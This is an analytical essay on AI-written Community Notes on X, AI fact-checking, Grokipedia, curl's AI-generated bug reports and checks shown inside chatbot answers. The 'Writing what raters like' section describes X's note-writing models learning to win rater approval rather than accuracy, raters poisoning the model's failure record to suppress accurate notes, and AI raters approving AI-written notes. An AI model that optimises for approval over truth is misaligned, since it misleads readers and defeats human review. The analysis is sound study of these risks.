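Li and Bakker describe the preference for AI notes as running across the political spectrum, which is true of the three broad groups they compared, but the preference nearly vanishes on the right. Centrists and raters at −0.5 on the left rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. At 0.5 on the right the advantage was 0.01, and beyond about 0.55 human notes rated higher. The weak preference on the right matters because a bridging algorithm needs approval from both sides.

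Another analysis recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Helpful status went to 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is still imperfect because a rater who reads two notes on the same post may judge the second in light of the first.

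Raters' tags suggest that the AI notes did well because people found them more neutral in tone and better sourced. Their lead was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, found a much larger gap in its seven months of data. X displayed 18.0% of 31,464 AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Unlike Li and Bakker, R Street did not compare notes on the same posts. The AI writers worked from feeds of posts that users had already questioned, while people wrote about anything, including a lot of cryptocurrency spam. Also, 17.6% of the human notes said that the post was *not* misleading, which the interface doesn't let a program say. If X never displays those notes, as in Twitter's early data, it displayed 10.8% of the remaining human notes.

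Raters complained in half of their Not Helpful ratings on AI notes that the post didn't need a note, compared with 42% of those on human notes. One AI note correctly explained the origin of a meme character under a post that was only a joke.

The AI writers' lead has shrunk as they have written more. They submitted 8,109 notes in February 2026, and in June the Community Writer alone submitted notes on about 40,000 posts. Over roughly the same period, the share of notes that reached Helpful status fell from 18.0% in R Street's data to 14.1% in a study of Collaborative Notes covering February to early May, and to 9.1% for the Community Writer in June. These figures cover different programs and count deleted notes differently, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. But a fall would be expected if the AI writers covered the easiest posts first and the number of raters stayed about the same.

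### Collaborative Notes

In February 2026, X tried a way to get more out of each contributor. When a writer with a good record flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate the note and can suggest changes in their own words, and the software decides whether to write a new version. A resident who had read the auditor's report could point to the right page without writing a note herself.

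*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Of the suggestions, 40% disputed a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note at all, and 5% objected to AI being involved. Nearly half of the suggestions contained nothing that anyone could check. The software adopted 38% of the complaints about sources, but only 1% of the suggestions that expressed a moral or personal opinion.

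The suggestions seem to have helped. The final version of a note scored higher on average than the first, and adopting a suggestion that disputed a claim was associated with an increase of about 0.085 in the score, which must reach 0.40 for a note to be displayed. That estimate comes from only 285 revisions. Some of the improvement may also be luck, because the software is quickest to replace notes with bad scores, and a note with few ratings can score badly by chance.

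Only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The median Collaborative Note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. X treats each version as a new note with no ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next. This seems an obvious improvement, although an old rating may no longer apply to a note whose main claim has changed.

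The format has also failed to bring in new people so far. Of its raters, 83% had already earned the right to write notes. Its raters had made 936 ratings each on average, compared with 252 for raters of other notes, and they were more polarised. However, 76.5% of the posts with a Collaborative Note had no other note, so the format did reach posts that other writers had not covered.

### Who runs the bots?

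For a year, outsiders could see how much the AI accounts wrote but not who ran most of them. In May 2026 Indicator reported that power over the notes was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. R Street wrote that small operators, often individuals, had built the most productive AI writers, and used this to argue against state AI laws. It also admitted that it couldn't tell who ran the accounts.

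Around the start of October, X published its paper and the program's code. DiResta and two Indicator journalists then found that six accounts running the Community Writer had written more than 90% of all AI notes in September, and 55% of all Helpful notes. Twitter had started the programme so that users, instead of the company, would judge what was misleading. DiResta and her colleagues concluded that X had taken back much of that power.

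X answers that raters still decide. Miller and colleagues call human contributors the "ultimate authority" and say that the Community Writer has no special access to the interface and must earn its quota like any other program. Keith Coleman, X's head of product for the notes and a co-writer of the paper, had told Indicator in May that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", pointing to the growing number on display. That number also depends on how many notes X's own program submits.

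Raters can veto notes, and the bridging algorithm makes it hard for X to display a slanted note that only one camp likes. But X's program picks which posts get a draft note, shows raters one draft in six, and can withdraw a note after three ratings. Miller and colleagues give the number of drafts it held back but not their subjects, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the program avoids certain topics or certain people's posts. Anyone can inspect the published code and instructions, which is a better safeguard than most platforms offer.

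Raters also have no control over a note that is still a proposal. Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote the false proposed note that misled Senator Ted Cruz about a Boston protest, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

Miller and colleagues also say that AI notes add to human ones instead of replacing them. In June, 42% of posts with a Helpful note had no note from a person, which they take to mean that people saw the AI note and were content with it. But some of those people might have written a note if the AI hadn't proposed one first, as it did on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed notes. The totals also suggest some replacement. If X displayed 1.86 times as many notes in September 2026 as a year before, and its own accounts wrote 55% of them, then all other writers produced at most 0.84 times the old total, so human-written Helpful notes fell by at least 16%. AI may not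 be the only cause, since Indicator had already reported that the number of people writing notes each month fell 8.4% as the programme shrank in 2025. The number of notes people wrote was still fairly steady in R Street's data, which end in March 2026.

### What does it take to run a rival?

X can run its own models on its own data, but an outsider building a rival to the Community Writer must pay for a model and for access to posts on X, which often contain the evidence a note needs. Submitting notes on 40,000 posts in four weeks takes about 1,430 notes a day, nearly three times the limit for one account, so the outsider would also need several accounts with excellent records.

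DiResta met some of these obstacles with her election-rumour program, which she supervises by hand. She found that some official websites block automated visitors, and that officials often explain incidents on Facebook or X, where a person can read the explanation but her program often can't. The program could read X if she paid for access or for Grok, but DiResta remarks that she would then be paying to correct lies that other people earn money by posting.

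Timing was harder to solve. A rumour may be about something that happened an hour ago, and some rumours turn out to be true. Only someone who knows the polling station or counting room can say what happened, and those people are busy on election day. In 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ran a website that quickly explained such rumours, which a program like hers could have cited.

Invented sources are an easier problem to solve. In *World's First AI Community Note*, the developer Nathan Young describes a program that opens each link and checks that the page supports the note. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Alex Mahadevan describes a program with a stricter rule, which he runs for the journalism institute Poynter. It can cite only links returned by a search, and it discards any note in which the model has typed a web address itself. It also produces no note if the fact-check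 it finds is on the same topic but doesn't address the post's exact claim.

Mahadevan wanted his program to tackle political misinformation, so he limits it to American politics and expects a low success rate. Under X's rules, a program with a hit rate of 5% may submit 15 notes a day, while one that sticks to easier subjects and reaches 20% may submit 500. The quota protects raters' time, but it also gives developers a reason to avoid the posts where corrections are most contested.

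### Writing what raters like

The Community Writer goes further than a quota would require. X trained one of its drafting models on what raters had found helpful, and raters' past behaviour also shaped the models that choose posts, select or reject drafts, and delete notes. Some of this is good for readers, since raters reward clear notes with neutral wording and decent sources.

The models learn to predict agreement rather than accuracy. If the mayor's supporters would reject the auditor's figure of $52 million, a note giving that figure counts as a failure, just as a note with a made-up figure would, and the efficient choice is not to write it. The correct notes DiResta described about the Los Angeles vote count are also failures by this measure, so a program that learns from such cases becomes less likely to write similar notes.

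Raters could exploit the Community Writer's record of failures to suppress notes on a subject. The program compares each draft with its recent failures, which include notes it deleted because of poor early ratings. If a group consistently rejected accurate notes about one politician, those notes could fill the record, and the program might then hold back similar drafts before anyone saw them. X limits this risk by telling the model to reject only drafts that match a specific earlier mistake. The model that chooses posts has a similar weakness. It learns from whether a post ended up with a Helpful note, so a misleading post that every writer ignored counts as an example of a post to skip.

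AI writers still write political notes, though. In R Street's data, X displayed 15.8% of the political notes written by AI and 5.7% of those written by people. A carefully worded correction can probably win over some raters who would reject a blunt one, and an AI writer is more likely than an angry volunteer to word a note carefully. But the AI writers' 15.8% rate on politics is below their 18.0% average and well below their 22.2% rate on celebrities and entertainment.

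To relieve the shortage of ratings, R Street proposes adding AI raters trained on past human ratings and giving them less weight than human raters. This would weaken the main safeguard, which is the raters' ability to notice what the writer got wrong. If one model learns to write what raters like and another learns to imitate the raters, the second will tend to approve the first one's work for the same reasons, including the bad ones.

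It is also unclear how accurate the AI notes are. Li and Bakker, R Street, and De and colleagues all measured whether raters approved of them. The specialists who checked the vaccine notes read only notes written before X allowed AI writers. A few specialists could check a random sample of the Community Writer's 3,637 successful notes in the same way in a matter of days.

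## Can volunteers keep up with AI-generated content?

X designed Community Notes for public posts. Most AI output has only one reader, and there is far more of it than there are posts. Whether volunteers could check it depends first on whether they have something to attach a note to.

### Where can a note attach?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what the town's bridge cost, and it wrongly answers $40 million. Volunteers can't find the error because the answer appears in a private conversation. Only the person who asked could check it, and she asked because she didn't know the cost.

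If somebody publishes an AI answer, such as an article about the bridge, it has an address, and an overlay can anchor a note to its text. But AI also makes it easy to publish pages that hardly anyone visits. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that the site has more than 6 million articles and received an estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026. That is about one visit per article, and millions of articles got none.

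Finally, if a chatbot learned the wrong figure of $40 million from the town's page, it will probably give that figure to everyone who asks, and AI-written articles will repeat it. Claim matching could then attach one note to all of these outputs, even to private answers if the software ran on the reader's own computer. Claim matching can't help with a figure that the chatbot invents for one person.

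### How many answers are there for each note?

In the four weeks that X measured in June 2026, its own AI program wrote 3,637 Helpful notes, 52% of the total. All writers, including that program, therefore produced about 250 a day. If a billion people each asked a chatbot one question a day, there would be one Helpful note for every 4 million answers.

The published figures for ChatGPT alone are higher. In mid-2025 its users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. OpenAI has not published a newer count, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, but its audience has grown from about 700 million weekly users to 1.2 billion. Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, gave the new figure on 2 November, as 金融界's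 *OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿* (2026) reported. (This Chinese financial site's article carries a notice that AI generated it, so it is itself published AI output. 新浪网's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from a Chinese news portal, gives the same user count.)

If weekly users still send an average of about 3.6 messages a day each, ChatGPT now receives 4.3 billion messages a day, or 17 million for every Helpful note. That average may have risen or fallen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, but ChatGPT had gained 200 million users in the 60 days before Fry spoke, and new users send fewer messages.

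Another of Fry's figures suggests that 4.3 billion is not far too high. He put ChatGPT's search-type queries at about 20% of Google's. Google handled about 14 billion searches a day in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*, so ChatGPT would now get about 2.8 billion search-type queries a day. That is more than its total daily messages in mid-2025, and search-type queries are the most likely to have a checkable answer.

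Most AI answers don't need a correction. If one in 1,000 contains an error that deserves a note, which is a guess, that is still 4.3 million errors a day. Even if software found them all and drafted the notes, each note would need about ten ratings, at perhaps a minute and a half each. Rating alone would take 1.1 million hours a day, or 134,000 people working eight-hour days. X's contributors, whose ratings already limit how many notes appear, supply the equivalent of about 500 people. They could keep up only if they stopped rating notes on posts and fewer than about one answer in 260,000 had such an error.

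Checking a random sample of answers could estimate the error rate with far less work than checking every answer, but it would correct only the errors in the sample.

### Can one note serve many answers?

This arithmetic understates what notes can do, because it counts every answer separately. One note on a recurring claim can serve thousands of answers, and notes accumulate. At 250 a day, there would be about 91,000 after a year. If each matched 47 wrong answers a day, they would cover all 4.3 million daily errors. Some false claims would easily appear in more than 47 answers a day. The false claim about Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles had about 25 million views on X, and many people who saw it probably asked a chatbot whether it was true.

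Many errors, however, are seen by only one user, such as when a chatbot misreads her contract or introduces a bug into her code. Notes would also be most plentiful for famous false claims, which chatbots are least likely to get wrong because so many web pages refute them. The main exception is rumours that are a few hours old. A model has little else to go on for these, but notes are often late or missing too.

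Displaying the notes would also cause false alarms. If claim-matching software wrongly marked 1% of the sound answers, it would produce 43 million false marks a day and at most 4.3 million correct ones, so at most about 9% of its marks would be correct.

A chatbot could avoid most of these false alarms by looking up notes before it answers. X publishes its notes, and a single accurate one could improve the answer for everyone who asks. X forbids developers to train a foundation model on its content, as Miller and colleagues mention, but that ban probably doesn't cover looking up a note to answer a question. This is the strongest case for volunteers, because their notes would be useful even when an answer has no web address and only one reader.

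The same route also spreads mistakes. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, so Grokipedia is still a minor source. But one wrong article there can affect many private answers that volunteers can't see.

### Banning or deleting AI text

Several volunteer communities have already had to handle AI-written material in bulk. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned it in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release. Moderators no longer had to check whether AI-written answers were correct, but they had to judge which answers were AI-written, and they had no source to consult for that. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the ban as imperfectly enforced. According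 to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), users of various platforms with AI policies complained that moderators had deleted their answers by mistake, and unclear rules led to a moderators' strike in 2023.

Wikipedia's editors adopted a narrower rule in August 2025. Deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion, but administrators can now skip it if the article shows that AI wrote it and nobody checked it, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. The evidence can be a phrase meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your article about", or plainly false references. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, an editor explained that people could generate bogus articles quickly, so editors needed to delete them just as quickly.

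An administrator can spot a leftover chatbot phrase in seconds. But the rule misses an article that cites real, relevant sources for things they don't say, and somebody has to open every source to catch it. Wiki Education is a non-profit that helps students and academics write for Wikipedia. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how it used an AI detector to check the 3,078 articles created through its programmes since 2022. The detector flagged 178. Even with the list narrowed by software, about half of the organisation's employees spent a month reviewing those articles in the summer of 2025.

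Wikipedia has since shifted more of this work to the people who want to add AI text. Under a guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), editors should not generate new articles from scratch with language models. Another Wikipedia procedure, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, requires anyone who wants to restore removed AI text to first check that its sources are reliable and support it, and to rewrite it where necessary.

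This reverses the default on an overlay. A misleading post on X stays up without a note when raters can't agree, whereas a passage removed from Wikipedia stays out if nobody has time to check it. Wikipedia's rule is much better for a small group of volunteers, but it works only for people who control the page, and it will also remove some sound text.

### curl's bug bounty

curl is a program for transferring data that runs inside billions of phones, cars and other devices. Its volunteers and staff check reports of security flaws, and until early 2026 the project paid between $500 and $10,000 for a real one. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025), curl's lead developer, wrote that three or four reports a week were arriving. Assessing one took the seven-member security team anywhere from hours to several days.

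Before AI, writing a report was also slow, because a person had to find something suspicious and work out why it mattered. With a chatbot, anyone could request an alarming report and send it on. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing real flaws had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. One report included a faked debugging session for an attack on a function that didn't exist in curl. At four hours a report, the low end of his range, the team would have needed about 100 hours to find each real flaw, up from 24.

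Stenberg tried several ways to deter bad reports. A form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and a few days later Stenberg wrote that this might not make much difference.

Then the reports improved. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by April invented flaws were no longer a problem, and 15 to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, back to the level before AI. Ending the payments may have helped, but better AI tools were probably the main cause, because people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same change.

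Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and good ones take longer to handle. The team can dismiss an invented flaw fairly quickly, but it has to understand a real defect, decide how dangerous it is and fix it. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026, about ten new reports were arriving each day. At four hours each, that is 40 hours of work a day for a team of about seven.

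On 5 November, Anthropic, whose scanning service curl had joined, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found nothing wrong in three cases. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the weakness it described. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) pointed to a real defect, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. The second figure is low partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

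The reports often come with code that reproduces the problem, so they are easier to check than a claim about a bridge. Even so, curl needed more people. Since 26 October it has handled less serious reports in public, so outsiders can comment and help write fixes. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. The project has also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, whether or not they use AI. Like X's quota for AI note writers, this limit protects the time of the people who check.

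### Can an AI review the corrections?

Grokipedia, which xAI launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, left the checking to AI as well. Readers could select a passage and suggest a change. Grok then accepted or rejected it, at first in a median time of about three minutes. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (February 2026) reported that Grok had also become the main source of suggestions, so it was mostly approving its own suggestions.

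DiResta and Robertson examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 articles. Until late April 2026, Grok approved 76.5% of the factual ones. The approval rate doesn't show how many decisions were right, and an earlier analysis found spam, vandalism and political slant as well as real corrections among the suggestions. But no group of volunteers could have answered so many people so fast.

Grokipedia's reviews of suggestions stopped around 24 April, less than six months after its launch. When DiResta and Robertson published their findings in August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, and they had found no article whose text had changed since the reviews stopped. The backlog included requests from several readers to mention that SpaceX had listed its shares in June. xAI had announced nothing, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was preparing a new version or had given up on the project.

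The record of past corrections was also unreliable. Grokipedia anchors each suggestion to the text the reader selected, and an apparent mass rewrite on 14 March broke many of the anchors. The system then marked previously accepted corrections as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". Nine of the ten accepted changes to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them. Anchors have always broken when pages change, but an AI publisher can rewrite a whole encyclopedia at once.

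An independent overlay could have kept the readers' corrections visible, but with about one visit per article a month, hardly anyone would have seen them. Wikipedia readers can edit an article themselves and argue for the change in public, while Grokipedia's readers can only request one. They therefore depended entirely on xAI keeping the reviewer switched on.

### Are the experts leaving?

A few people do much of the checking in these communities. Thirteen users made 42.6% of all human suggestions on Grokipedia, nearly 40,000 in total, and the most active one corrected about 4,000 articles. If people like these leave, a community loses a far larger share of its checking than of its users.

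The most evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where new questions fell 76.5%, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*. The fall had more than one cause, since question-and-answer sites were already struggling before ChatGPT. Yahoo Answers, for example, closed in 2021. But Han and colleagues point out that Reddit, where people mostly go to talk, did not see a comparable decline.

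They also had an AI model sort 54,600 questions, nearly all about the programming language Python, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% before ChatGPT's release to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The number of advanced questions did not necessarily rise, since applying these shares to the whole site gives about 16,000 in November 2022 and at most 14,000 in December 2024. Programmers seem to have taken their easy questions to chatbots, leaving a smaller site with the questions that chatbots answered less well.

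Fewer easy questions could have given experts more time for hard ones, but the evidence conflicts on whether experts stayed. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises earlier research in which the decline was concentrated among newer users, while experienced contributors stayed active. In a July TechRadar article, *Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival*, Amir (2026) reports on research which found that AI had pushed expert contributors away. Experts may have stayed at first and left once there was less to answer, or the studies may have defined experts differently. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) points out that AI can either replace or support participation, and that totals for a whole site can't show who changed their behaviour.

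Losing newcomers matters even if today's experts stay, because some people who ask basic questions would have learned enough to answer them later. A chatbot may teach them just as well, but then they have less reason to join the site and correct other people's answers.

Experts can also burn out, even where a project is thriving. Mostly accurate reports were wearing out curl's key maintainers. In a May 2026 post that Willison (2026) quoted, Stenberg wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. Five months later he wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and "brought to the brink of what we can muster".

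## Do checks shown inside AI answers help readers?

Third Voice and Sidewiki required readers to install software. A chatbot company controls the answer itself, so it can put a source link or a coloured mark beside any sentence without that step. Software produces the mark, so it can appear even on an answer that only one person will see. If a chatbot tells someone that the town's bridge cost $40 million, she could see a warning beside the figure at once. Whether the warning helps her depends on its accuracy and on what she does about it.

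### From a sentence to a mark

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) built a checker to measure how well these summaries' sources support them. It works much as a checker inside a product would. Suppose an Overview reads, "The new bridge cost $40 million. It opened in May and replaced the ferry."

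1. **Split.** A language model breaks the text into claims that each state one fact, and replaces pronouns with names. The last sentence becomes "The town's new bridge opened in May" and "The town's new bridge replaced the ferry."
2. **Fetch.** The software downloads the pages that the Overview cites. If an answer had no citations, a product would have to search the Web here.
3. **Label.** A model compares each claim with the text of those pages and chooses one of five labels.

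| Label | Meaning | Example from an Overview | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (another page gave 2023) | 1.4% |
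| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS | 7.0% |

When people checked 100 of the labels by hand, they agreed with 98. The software was less reliable at splitting text into facts, missing about 17% of them in a sample of Overviews. In a product, those facts would have no mark.

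The labels show only whether a claim matches its cited sources. If the Overview cites the town's page, the claim that the bridge cost $40 million is labeled Clear even though it is wrong. To catch the error, the checker would need to find the auditor's report.

### Google's double-check button

Google once offered a check like this in its chatbot, Gemini. According to Google's help page in 2024, a user could press a button under an answer to have the app search the Web and highlight some of the sentences. Green meant Google had found content that was probably similar to the sentence, and orange meant it had found content that was probably different, or nothing relevant. No highlight meant there was too little information to evaluate the sentence, or the sentence wasn't meant as a fact. The app skipped code and tables.

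Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* uses the button as an example of a product that shows its uncertainty. The app displayed each step as it worked, and a pop-up explained the colours. But orange covered both a figure that other pages contradicted and one that nobody else had written about. Green was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the linked page was not necessarily the one Gemini had used. Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* warned that a page presented as similar might even contradict Gemini, the same mistake Dispute Finder could make with margarine and butter.

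The FAQ still recommended the button in September 2025. By October 2026, the help page that had explained it was titled *View related sources from Gemini Apps* and described only a Sources button that opens a list of links. Google doesn't seem to have announced a change, so its reasons are unknown, and the feature may survive in some versions of the app. Readers who have only the list must compare the answer with the linked pages themselves.

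### How often do the sources support the sentence?

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites 2025 figures from Wu and colleagues, who tested seven models and found that between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support.

Four measurements from 2026 gave widely different results, mostly because they used different questions. Xu and colleagues used searches trending in March and April, half of them about sport. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, used hard factual questions with known answers. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, asked Google 3,611 health questions in September. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three Chinese models on biomedical research questions.

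| Questions | Claims that the cited sources support |
|---|---|
| Trending searches, AI Overviews | 89% |
| Hard factual questions, AI Overviews | 67% |
| Health questions, AI Overviews | about 57% |
| Biomedical research, three Chinese models | 37% fully, 47% partly |

Differences in method also explain some of the gap. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the Overview cited, while Webb looked only at the passages Google had linked. Agnoli and colleagues' software was stricter than people, so they raised its raw figure of 47%, and the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 69%. The biomedical test used only titles and abstracts, and abstracts often leave out the detail a claim rests on. But support seems to be weakest on difficult questions, where readers most need it.

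An unsupported claim can still be true. In Webb's test, 91% of the Overviews gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. The test also suggests that better models don't automatically give better citations. For 158 of the questions, Oumi could compare the answers with those from an earlier run on an older version of Gemini. The share of right answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were right but not fully supported rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi sells the kind of checking model it used, and 158 questions is a small sample. Google told The New York Times that the test questions contained errors and didn't resemble real searches, according to the Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

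Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between the support for each Overview and its score on a marking scheme that doctors had written. Overviews without sources scored as well as those with them. This may be because the model writes from memory and then looks for pages to attach. Consistent with that explanation, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes a finding that a model's decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the cited passage was its source. Among the six chatbots in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources second most often but came fifth for accuracy. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a relationship between citing sources and accuracy, but a reader can't judge an answer by counting its links.

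Some of the sources that AI answers cite are also AI output. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran a detector on pages cited by AI search engines and, of those it could read, classed about 16% as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and AI-written pages can be accurate, but an answer's perfect match with an AI-written page is weak evidence that the answer is true if nobody checked the page.

### Do readers open the links?

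People rarely click the links inside AI summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. Pew analysed 68,879 unique Google searches made that March by 900 American adults who let it track their browsing. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

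Pew reran the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so some participants may have seen a different page. It also recorded at most three sources per summary, so it would have missed clicks on any others. But even if it missed two thirds of the clicks, the click rate for links in summaries would be only 3%. PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025) reports that Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. Xu and colleagues cite a later randomized experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so Pew was probably right that summaries reduce those clicks. The experiment doesn't settle how many people click links inside a summary.

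Many readers don't need to click. Someone who wants to know when a match starts can reasonably accept the answer. But if more than four in ten cited health claims lack support, as Agnoli and colleagues estimate, almost no one who reads them will find out.

Links can still make a wrong answer more convincing to readers who don't open them. Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Ding and colleagues in which people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers included citations, even random ones. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations.

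### What does an unmarked sentence mean?

Coloured marks take less effort to use than links, but they may mislead readers about the text left unmarked. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which warning labels on some false headlines made people think the unlabelled headlines were more accurate. Readers seem to have assumed that a headline without a warning had passed a check.

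Readers would be partly right to trust unflagged claims more. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 factual claims, ten of them false, and the product flags six of the false ones and five of the true ones. Of the 89 claims left unflagged, four are false, an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 10% for all 100 claims.

Suppose an AI answer contains ten false claims and the checks flag six of them. The checks would help a reader who used to believe everything, because he would now accept four false claims instead of ten. They could harm a careful reader who used to catch eight by looking up the important figures. If she now looks up only the flagged claims, she will catch six.

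In Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, the effect disappeared when some true headlines also carried a "verified" label, because a missing label then suggested that nobody had checked the headline. Google's green highlights might have worked the same way. But the sentences without highlights included opinions as well as facts the software couldn't evaluate, and only readers who opened the explanation would have known this.

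A language model gives a probability to each word it writes, so a product can colour the improbable ones without running a search. The best evidence that marks inside answers can reduce misplaced trust comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), a set of online experiments by Microsoft researchers. Participants compared products using an AI search tool, and many accepted its mistakes. Those who saw colour-coded confidence highlighting spotted wrong information much more often and made more accurate choices.

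That was one experiment with a model that is now old. This kind of highlighting can also expose only the errors a model is unsure about. If the town's page and three newspapers all give $40 million, the model will probably produce that figure with high confidence, and the reader will see no highlighting.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

On X, people can ask an AI to check someone else's post by replying with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok answers publicly within seconds. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025.

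Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok, a tenth of those that used certain common phrases in January and February 2026. Only 3.3% of the posts that people had questioned displayed a Community Note, and Grok gave about 30 answers for every post that did. Grok can also confirm that a post is accurate, whereas X never displays a Community Note that does so. When Grok gave a verdict of true or false, it judged 51% of the posts true.

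Readers often had little besides Grok's verdict to judge by. Only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link, and 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

Fact-checkers agree with Grok about as often as they agree with each other, which isn't very often. Wack and Warren report Renault and colleagues' latest figures, in which Grok's verdict matched a professional's on 57.9% of 188 posts and the professionals matched one another on 59.3%. The gap was wider in an earlier sample of 100 posts, at 54.5% against 64.0%. Renault and colleagues also showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans and found that the checks improved the accuracy of their beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's checks when they knew Grok had written them.

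Grok does worst with breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) studied its answers during the fighting that June. In one case, Digital Journal reported, Grok told users that an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv appeared to be real. Other models also make mistakes. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began putting the claims it was checking to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing its own articles. It found multiple errors. One model, for example, accepted a fake council poster as official. Full Fact picks claims that need a fact-checker, so its questions are harder than typical ones, but they are also about the claims people most want checked.

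### Can one model catch another's mistakes?

A company could have a separate model check its chatbot's answers before anyone sees them. OpenAI tested a version of this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. To create examples with known answers, contractors inserted bugs into the code and described them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reports that on code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also invented some. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

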